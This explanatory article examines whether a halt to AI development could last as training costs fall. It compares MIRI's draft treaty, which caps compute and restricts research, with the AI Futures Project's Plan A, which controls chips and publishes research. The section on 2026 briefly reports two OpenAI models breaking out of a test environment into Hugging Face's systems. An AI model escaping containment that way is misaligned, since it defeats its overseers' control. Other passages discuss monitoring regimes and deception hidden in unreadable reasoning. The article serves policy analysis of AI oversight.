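# The falling cost of reaching a given AI capability and whether a halt to AI development could last

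## What falling training costs are and why they matter to a halt

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a given level of ability falls from year to year because researchers find methods that need less computation, engineers prepare better data, and chipmakers sell more computing speed for the same money. At first, only the richest companies can afford to train a system to a new level of ability. A few years later smaller firms can afford it, then university groups, and sometimes individuals.

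This trend matters particularly to proposals for a halt, an enforced stop to the training of more capable general-purpose AI models. Under a halt, the leading developers would stay at the capability level they had reached when it began, but the cost of reaching that level might keep falling for everyone else, including a government or company working in secret. If it fell far enough, the halt would fail even if it stopped every large laboratory, because a developer small enough to escape notice could train the next model. Researchers disagree about how soon that would happen and whether anything could prevent it.

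### Compute, capability and efficiency

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The company OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It was the first model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), a paper on how falling training costs spread AI abilities to more developers. The computing for GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3, cost at least $4.6 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

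Running a finished model (inference) takes far less computing power than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) for training, but that only a few can run it afterwards. This is the main reason plans for a halt focus on training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that larger initial training runs still improve models, but that a growing share of the gains comes from refining models after that stage and from letting them compute for longer before they answer.

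Measuring the cost of a given capability requires fixing a level of capability. Pilz and colleagues separate performance, a number such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with training, but capabilities can appear abruptly and are harder to measure. In practice, researchers choose a score on a benchmark, which is a standard test, and ask how much compute a developer needed to reach it. Flaws in the test affect the result, since developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it equally useful elsewhere.

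Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained per unit of training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better method shifts the whole curve to the left. If a new method cuts the compute needed for some level of capability to a fifth, a developer can reach that level with less compute, or use the same amount as before to get a model that would previously have needed five times as much. Familiar examples are filtering the training data and replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer that current language models use. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better data.

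In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Someone must already have built the stronger model, but the developer does not have to repeat that work. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model, and took about 3% of the compute used to train the original.

The remaining component is hardware price-performance, the computing speed per dollar spent on chips. For GPUs used in machine learning, it doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021.

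The best-known example of the combined effect is in image recognition. According to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, the lowest cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from $1,112.6 in 2017 to $4.6 in 2021, a factor of about 240. Published trends in hardware and algorithms explain most of this fall. Over four years, hardware price-performance doubles twice, which gives a factor of 4. Better image-recognition algorithms halve the necessary compute about every nine months, which gives a factor of about 40. Together, these trends give a factor of about 160.

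The cost of training language models has also fallen. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who spent about $73 and three hours matching GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy puts the decline at 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Both examples involve small systems that hobbyists and competition entrants had strong reasons to revisit, so they are better evidence that costs fall than of how fast they fall for the largest models.

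### A simple model of falling costs

Pilz and colleagues put these pieces into a short formal model. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute, b the resulting compute budget in operations, and p the performance of the trained model. Then

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

where f_h stands for hardware price-performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. Putting one into the other gives

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

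and f_c is what they call compute efficiency, the conversion of dollars into performance. The model assumes that the developer has enough data. It also assumes that both functions improve with time: next year the same money buys more operations, and the same operations yield better performance. It follows that next year's f_c(i) is greater than this year's for every sum i.

That inequality has two consequences. If a developer spent i₀ this year and reached performance p₀, the same sum will buy better performance next year. This is the performance effect. If performance falls without jumps as spending falls, some smaller sum i₁ will buy exactly p₀ next year, so developers who could afford i₁ but not i₀ can now reach it. This is the access effect. On a graph of performance against money, the performance effect is the upward shift of the curve and the access effect is the leftward shift of the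 same curve.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first made this argument about data, before it was applied to compute, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They asked whether large technology firms' position would weaken if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. They concluded that this intuition was only partly right, because the large firms also gain.

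Pilz and colleagues show why with an example of three developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the large investor can afford to train one first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to a considerably better model, so the three developers stay in the same order as they all advance.

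In practice, leaders have had further advantages that the basic model leaves out. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the biggest spenders, and the leading laboratories have grown reluctant to publish their methods. But followers have advantages too. Some developers release their models' parameters, the numbers that training produced, and a determined state can try to steal the parameters that other developers keep private. A follower that obtains the parameters either way gets the capability without paying for the training.

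### What a halt changes

Developers who obey a halt lose the performance effect. Their methods may improve and their chips may get cheaper, but they cannot legally use either to build a more capable model. The access effect continues. The highest capability reached before the halt, the frozen frontier, stays fixed while followers approach it.

Suppose a leader spends a hundred times as much as a follower, and compute efficiency rises tenfold a year, multiplying what a given budget can do. After two years, the follower's unchanged budget does what a hundred times as much money did at the start, so the follower reaches the leader's old position. Without a halt, the leader advances by the same factor over those two years, and the follower stays two years behind indefinitely. If a halt stops the leader at the start, the follower closes the gap in two years.

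Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call performance ceilings. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, extra efficiency did little for the leaders, while smaller developers kept catching up. A halt creates such a ceiling by law, but unlike perfect digit recognition, a legal ceiling can be exceeded. A covert project, meaning a hidden effort to develop AI in breach of the halt, would have no reason to stop at the frozen frontier and could go on to take the lead.

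A halt would also weaken defenses against misuse. While the leaders stay ahead, they can use their better models to counter the misuse of weaker ones, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before others exploit them. If the leaders stopped advancing, others would gradually catch up in model quality, though the leaders would still own enough chips to run many more copies.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a regime that sets a legal cap on the compute used to train any single model. States would gather all larger clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would undermine the cap, and inspect one another's compliance. People could still run existing models. Rising algorithmic efficiency weakens this regime in two ways. A dangerous model may come to need less compute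 than the cap allows, and then governments must lower the cap. It may also come to need so few chips that it can be trained on a cluster too small to be monitored. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controls on compute would probably be unworkable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the share of the world's compute under monitoring has to grow over time or be large from the beginning.

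A regime of this kind also makes better methods matter more than cheaper chips. In an open market, a follower's budget is a sum of money, and cheaper chips help as much as better methods. A covert project under a halt may have plenty of money but no legal way to buy chips. Its limit is b in the formal model, the number of operations it can carry out on the hardware it has hidden or smuggled. Cheaper chips help the project only if it can get them, but it can learn better methods from a published paper or a newly hired researcher and use them on the hardware it already has.

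### Catch-up and frontier progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post that MIRI published in December 2025, distinguishes two rates that the phrase "algorithmic progress" covers. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the least training compute known to reach a given capability falls each year. If the least training compute known to reach a certain benchmark score was 10^25 FLOP one January and 10^24 the next, the catch-up rate was tenfold. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms and data raise the best capability available for a given amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a common scale, estimates progress both with capability held fixed and with compute held fixed.

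Catch-up is fairly easy to measure from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating something that never happened, such as how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with today's compute. Researchers usually do this by training models of different sizes with the old methods and extrapolating.

The rate at which followers catch up can't be calculated directly from the rate of progress at the frontier, as it could be if every improvement shifted the curve of capability against compute by the same distance along its whole length. Followers can distil from a stronger model or use it to generate training data, and knowing that a capability is achievable saves them from exploring dead ends. Both advantages make catch-up faster than progress at the frontier. However, extra compute may bring diminishing returns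 at the frontier, in which case better methods are worth more there than the catch-up rate suggests. Some innovations are also scale-dependent, meaning that their efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute, so a laboratory with an enormous cluster benefits much more from them than a hidden project with a small one.

The catch-up rate matters most to whether a halt can last, because it measures how fast the compute needed to reach a known capability falls. A covert project would have to reproduce such a capability with fewer chips than its first developer used. Frontier progress becomes important afterwards, because it affects how far the project could go beyond the frozen frontier with the hardware it has, and how large a jump would follow if the halt ended. By Barnett's count, published estimates of the yearly fall in compute needs range from 3-fold to 60-fold, and the high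 end comes from the MIRI post.

All of these estimates come from years in which the frontier was moving, so they are less reliable when applied to a halt. A developer who matched an older model in 2025 could often learn from newer and better ones. Under a halt, no better models would appear, at least in public, although people would still be using the best existing ones.

### The question in 2026

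On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The number of signatures soon passed 1,300. The signatories worry that AI systems may soon take over the work of AI research, and that development could then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which they say the world now lacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

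The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. The timing was partly due to an incident OpenAI had just disclosed, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington) points out that "pacing" could cover many different policies. The version IFP prefers is far short of a halt: companies would move staff and chips away from the riskiest automated research, and capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. But the more strictly a policy holds back the leaders, the more it exposes them to the access effect. Automated research, the subject of the letter, could make this worse, because finding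 more efficient training methods is intellectual work that AI systems may learn to do relatively early.

Whether a halt could last therefore depends on how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls, whether it would fall as fast for a small hidden project as for a commercial laboratory, and whether it would keep falling once nobody was training larger models for others to learn from. It also depends on how many chips would remain outside the controls, in smuggled stocks, in military sites or in countries that refused to join, and on whether governments could restrict research, which spreads more easily than hardware. The last factor is how far the most capable models at the start of the halt would exceed what a small hidden project could train.

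## The case for restricting both chips and research

Barnett and his colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team argue that a halt would have to restrict AI research as well as AI chips. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their plan says that if anyone builds it with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". They doubt that researchers will soon learn to build it safely, so they want a halt that could last for decades. Over that time, even slow algorithmic progress would make a limit on computing power ineffective. If algorithmic efficiency grew by only 30% a year, it would rise about 190-fold in twenty years.

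### Why one limit is not enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to progress at the frontier. Each year, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold, training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly twofold to sixfold.

A compute cap limits only compute, so developers would have a strong incentive to improve their methods and data, and the best legal model would keep improving. A ban on research without a compute cap would also fail, because developers could train larger models with the methods they already have.

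Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out their plan as a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They grant that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they would rather not propose it. But they use an estimate that steady progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer cut the requirement about 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump during a halt might come with little warning. Someone might even find an approach that needs far fewer chips than deep learning, the training of large neural networks used for current AI. Scher and colleagues think there is plenty of room for such discoveries, since people learn from much less data than today's models do.

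### The draft agreement

The draft appeared in November 2025 and has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and maintain the technical rules.

The central rule bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must disclose its code, data and compute estimate in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. These runs may use only approved techniques, which makes it harder to exploit methods developed in breach of the research rules. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of these models are already public, and Scher and colleagues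 accept that nobody could stop people from running them, but think that governments could prevent large modifications.

Members would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities open to inspectors. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold fits the training limits because 16 H100s, used efficiently, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore train small models freely but would struggle to reach the cap without more chips hidden elsewhere. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned.

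Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop wherever they could not do this. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They could normally sell chips to each other, but even among themselves they would need the Council's consensus to sell chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Scher and colleagues expect access to chips to give countries a reason to join. Non-members could still rent computing power inside member states, under the same monitoring as everyone else.

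The research article covers training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". It also covers techniques for spreading a training run over many small sites, designing more efficient AI chips, and improving how they are made. The draft counts selecting and generating training data as training methods, so data, the third input, also falls under the research rules. The Technical Body would sort restricted work into research that governments monitor and research they forbid. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host forbidden research, and officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

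The draft provides for lower thresholds if methods improve anyway. The Technical Body would test models from permitted training runs to see what a given amount of compute now achieves, and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a training threshold or the permitted cluster size immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

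The agreement has no expiry date. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues suggest that before the halt is lifted, research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have a record of success over several years, and experts should agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Deciding whether these conditions have been met would take judgment, and none of them has a date, so the limits would have to hold for an unknown length of time.

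### How a fixed cap erodes

Let g be the catch-up rate, and suppose that the cap stays at C operations. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken

C × g^t

operations at the start. With g = 3, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a 10^24 FLOP run after five years does what took 3^5 × 10^24, or about 2.4 × 10^26, when the cap took effect. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At this rate, a cap at a hundredth of the frontier's training compute would let developers match the frozen frontier legally after a little over four years.

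Governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the best legal model from improving. They would also have to shrink the largest permitted unmonitored cluster at the same rate to maintain the same safety margin.

| Years after the start | Starting compute that a 10^24 FLOP run now matches | Cap that holds capability constant | Unmonitored cluster with the same margin (H100-equivalents) |
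|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. So after about four years, the permitted cluster would have no more capacity than an ordinary computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

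The result depends heavily on g. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a median estimate of about tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to 400-fold that it calls quite unreliable. At tenfold, the 243-fold gain in the last row would take less than two and a half years, and at twofold it would take almost eight. The calculation also assumes that efficiency keeps rising under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two scale-dependent innovations, so past rates may not continue once training runs stop growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers facing a long-term limit would focus on making better use of small runs.

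### Why the cap is below the frontier

The proposed ban starts well below existing legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. A training run at the proposed cap would cost about a million dollars. The cap would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

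The team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Inspectors can calculate training compute beforehand. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Forecasts of a model's performance do not reliably show which particular abilities it will have, and they assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

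A low cap also leaves room for progress before the agreement starts, which the team imagined would be one to two years away. If training efficiency triples each year, a 10^24 FLOP run in late 2026 can do what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the draft appeared, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. The team calls its numbers a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that people develop illegally afterwards.

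A lot would stay legal. People could keep using existing models, including the most capable ones, and companies could sell services based on them. The Technical Body could approve runs above the cap for safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. Research on applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

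Permission to run existing models depends on what they can do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious that any of them could contribute substantially to building superintelligence. But MIRI's explanation of the thresholds already cited anecdotal evidence that models were speeding up development inside AI companies, a trend that later worried the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". If a model in legal use can discover better training methods, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train. Barnett considers controlling use much harder, because finished models run on so few chips.

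### Objections to the design

The most obvious drawback is the loss of beneficial AI. Scher and colleagues concede this, but say that continued use of existing models and the treaty's exceptions for narrow systems would partly make up for it. These exceptions would not replace a better general-purpose model, which might help in many fields at once. Scher and colleagues' main reply is that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, far more risk than society accepts from other technologies. Anyone who believes the chance is a thousand times lower will think the treaty gives up too much, whatever exceptions it contains.

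Some people who share the fears of Scher and colleagues would prefer a short pause because they think AI systems could soon do much of the alignment research. The team answers that the first systems able to help might fail at the hardest problems or might not be trustworthy, and that more capable ones would bring the danger the halt is meant to prevent. They accept that using AI for alignment research might work, but they would not rely entirely on it.

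One weakness of the draft is how broadly it defines "restricted research". The definition relies on words such as "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", and a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. The draft would have the Technical Body draw the boundary and revise it as the field changes, much as an American agency decides which nuclear information is secret. Researchers would have to accept the rule before knowing exactly what it forbids. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible effects outside AI but admit that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

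Enforcing these rules would also give governments new powers to watch chip owners and scientists. Scher and colleagues agree that an authoritarian government could misuse such powers. They consider the present course worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of ten people or fewer. Their argument depends on superintelligence being within reach, since otherwise the surveillance has drawbacks without preventing anything.

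The opposite complaint is that the plan is too lenient because it lets members keep their chips. A country that broke the agreement could move quickly with its chips intact, but might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had destroyed the chips and closed the factories. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, illustrates the problem with a model of a pause during which each side's computing power doubles every six months. A rival six months behind the leader needs twelve months to reach the frozen frontier if it starts cheating at once, but fewer than six if it waits two years. The scenario is invented, but it shows how a larger stock of chips makes cheating faster even if methods don't improve. The draft partly addresses this by letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Beyond that, Scher and colleagues rely on inspection and the threat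 of enforcement, and defend the choice as a compromise that keeps existing AI services running.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments would have to keep tightening the limits. Scher and colleagues point to the regular tests and the emergency powers, but a lasting reduction needs both the United States and China to agree each time. The limits also can't be tightened much further. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, expect serious difficulty below 100, and admit that enforcing the limit of 16 would be a challenge from the start. They mention 8 as a possible next step. If progress is threefold a year, halving the limit offsets less than eight months of it.

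The proposal relies mainly on the research ban, which is meant to slow the progress that weakens the compute cap, so that the cap rarely needs large cuts. Barnett likewise expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The compute cap would delay AI development at first, but a halt of this design could last for decades only if the research ban worked.

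## The case for controlling computing power while research stays open

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed that governments control AI chips and publish almost all AI research. The scenario, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues, describes year by year how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters recommend this policy, which they call Plan A, but don't predict that it will happen. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says AI development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

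The team takes the danger of superintelligence as seriously as MIRI does, and lists a shutdown much like the one MIRI proposes among the alternatives. But it doubts that anyone can keep research secret from a determined state, and it doesn't expect a deal between rivals to last for decades.

### Counting chips and pausing

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains its first steps. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can inspect them all and direct new chips to licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records can be used to trace the rest. The team expects 98.5% of existing chips to be found. Each country then moves its chips to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors and monitoring equipment can check how it uses them.

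The scheme doesn't cover phones and laptops, because combining many small chips into one large training system works badly. According to a follow-up on the same blog, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

In the scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. The existing companies still train the models and sell access to them. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause at AI systems that match the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment inside data centres designed to contain them. Around 2040, once the governments are confident that their AI systems are aligned, they let development continue towards superintelligence.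 Plan A therefore freezes AI capabilities far above today's level and includes a planned end to the freeze.

Falling costs are one of Alexander's reasons for not waiting much longer, since inspections would be useless once a university laboratory's hardware could train a dangerous model. The team thinks some cheap measures would slow this trend, but that stopping it might take authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown. They prefer to finish the work the pause is for before costs fall that far. Alexander adds that the deal might collapse, and that a country hiding 1.5% of the chips might win a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.

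### Getting progress from chips

In the formal model, Plan A holds back improvements in algorithmic efficiency (f_a), which a covert project could copy, and lets the compute budget (b) grow for legal developers.

Suppose a covert project has a hundredth of the leaders' compute, and the leaders then make an advance equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. If the whole advance comes from published methods, the covert project can use them to reach the leaders' earlier capability with the chips it already has. If it comes from a hundred times more chips, the covert project is no closer to that capability, and the leaders now have 10,000 times its compute.

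Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, estimates that the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. That much hardware would make a race far faster if the deal broke down. To discourage cheating, the United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If one side broke the rules, the other could destroy its chips.

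Extra chips would also let developers choose safer methods. Current models reason largely in written words, which people can read and check for signs of deception. A more efficient model might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can read. If compute were plentiful, the two governments could ban neuralese, and companies could make up the lost performance with larger training runs.

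Some algorithmic progress would continue, and the scenario's regulators steer it towards improvements that are hard to copy. These include huge collections of training exercises, software designed for particular chips, and scale-dependent innovations, for which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds good evidence. Insights that can be explained in a short paper would still reach everyone.

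### Why the research is public

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* favours a policy of "total research transparency". Under this policy, nearly all code, algorithms and experimental results from the leading projects would become public almost immediately. Model weights (the trained parameters), much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay sealed inside the data centres. Anyone could buy time on the research clusters and run the same kinds of experiments as company staff.

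A limit on outgoing data protects the weights. Each research site could send out about one megabyte per second, or about 86 gigabytes a day. That is enough for a great deal of code and text, but a thief using the whole connection would need almost four months to copy out a 10-terabyte model. Alexander expects the models in the scenario to take decades.

The team accepts that covert projects would probably get the algorithms. A researcher can memorise an important idea and leave a guarded building with it, so real secrecy would mean keeping researchers on site and cutting off their contact with the outside. For protection, the team would rely mainly on regulators to prevent dangerous methods from being discovered.

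They also worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Governments would have to decide which methods to ban and how far to raise the capability ceiling. If no one outside the companies could see the evidence, officials would depend on experts whose employers have a stake in the answer. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could spot mistakes and violations. It would also be harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model.

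In *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice*, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered, and it couldn't ask AI companies open questions, such as how they train their models. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether any doors might be unlocked. The staff member concedes that full transparency would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and give up much of the American lead over China.

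Publication itself may do less to slow research than the team first hoped. They reasoned that a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals receive at once, but scientists like to publish, and some would work harder if they could. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean accepted this point on a podcast and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

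### How much a covert project could use

The team compares full transparency with two more secretive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site but can come and go, and auditors release redacted reports. Under algorithmic secrecy, researchers and auditors stay on site and send almost nothing out. The team's rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic secrecy.

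One of the scenario's authors used these figures to estimate how much of all AI progress a covert project could use. Let s be the share of progress that comes from algorithms and data, a the fraction of that part that leaks, and w the fraction of model weights that leak. The total is then

s × a + (1 − s) × w

The second term is included because a covert project can't copy a large training run but can steal the resulting model. The author sets s at one half, which for full transparency gives 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%.

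| Policy | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | All progress leaked, half from compute | All progress leaked, 80% from compute | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 21% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 10% | 40% |
| Algorithmic secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 3% | 0% |

The author's table labels the algorithm figures "defended", but the totals are correct only if those figures are the fractions leaked, and the transparency plan lists the same numbers as leaks. The 80% column applies the formula to a case in which Plan A gets most of its progress from chips, as intended. In that case, leakage under full transparency falls from 38% to 21%. Stolen weights would account for more than a third of the remaining leakage, so protecting the models from theft would matter almost as much as slowing algorithmic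 progress.

Moving from full to filtered transparency would cut leakage by 14 percentage points but hide half of the safety-relevant information from outsiders. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the covert project is. The leakage figures are weak evidence, since the team says its members are not security experts. It invites experts to make better forecasts, including of how long the leaks would take. The delay matters because a method that reaches a covert project after five years is much less useful to it than one that arrives the same week.

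### The chances of failure

The team estimates a roughly 48% chance that its proposed agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at all at only 3% to 15%. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs.

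If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 48% chance over ten years would mean about 6% a year and 73% over twenty years. This helps explain why the team prefers a pause with a planned end to the open-ended halt that MIRI wants.

The author who made the leakage estimates puts the risk from covert projects at around 20%. This includes cases where a covert project is only on course to overtake the legal developers, which forces them to speed up. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a roundup by thezvi, a team member gives a lower figure of about 10%. That estimate covers only a covert project that reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and it assumes the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The author who gave the 20% estimate considers a breakdown of the deal slightly less harmful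 than a successful covert project, but so much more likely that it is the greater risk overall.

Both estimates depend on how developers operating legally use the time. The same author gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if a ten-year slowdown relies on harsh compute caps alone, and 20% with no slowdown. Under harsh caps, safety researchers would have only weaker AI systems to study and use in their work. These are personal guesses, and the 95% assumes the deal survives and governments make good decisions throughout.

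### Limiting chips alone

A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce the scenario, prefers a variant called "Plan A*". Under it, governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of building many more, but would not try to stop algorithmic progress. The staff member thinks this would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on its own, because researchers short of chips would find better methods more slowly. Someone replying in the AI Futures Project's discussion ranked it among about five plans that can compete with the original plan.

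Controlling computing power while research stays open would work only if scarce chips slowed research a great deal. Suppose matching the frozen frontier initially takes a thousand times more compute than a covert project has. If the compute needed falls to a third every year, the project closes the gap in a little over six years. For the gap to last 15 years, the compute needed would have to fall by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, and for 30 years, about 1.3. That is possible if most progress depends on large experiments, but the evidence on this is still disputed.

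Davidson also favours starting with a freeze on hardware. He would ban the construction of new AI chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. He admits that software would probably leak to covert projects, but thinks better security would help, as would methods that work only at large scale or on the legal developers' own chips. His main argument is that governments could later build more chips if software turned out to be too dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres that already existed. He is unsure which approach is safer overall.

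Another commenter proposes going further and dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make advanced chips, and break up the teams that know how to build them. The commenter thinks it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, even if the agreement failed. One of the team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give a covert project a bigger advantage in a world with few other chips. The commenter answered that AI chips mostly wear out after about five years and that spies would probably discover the project.

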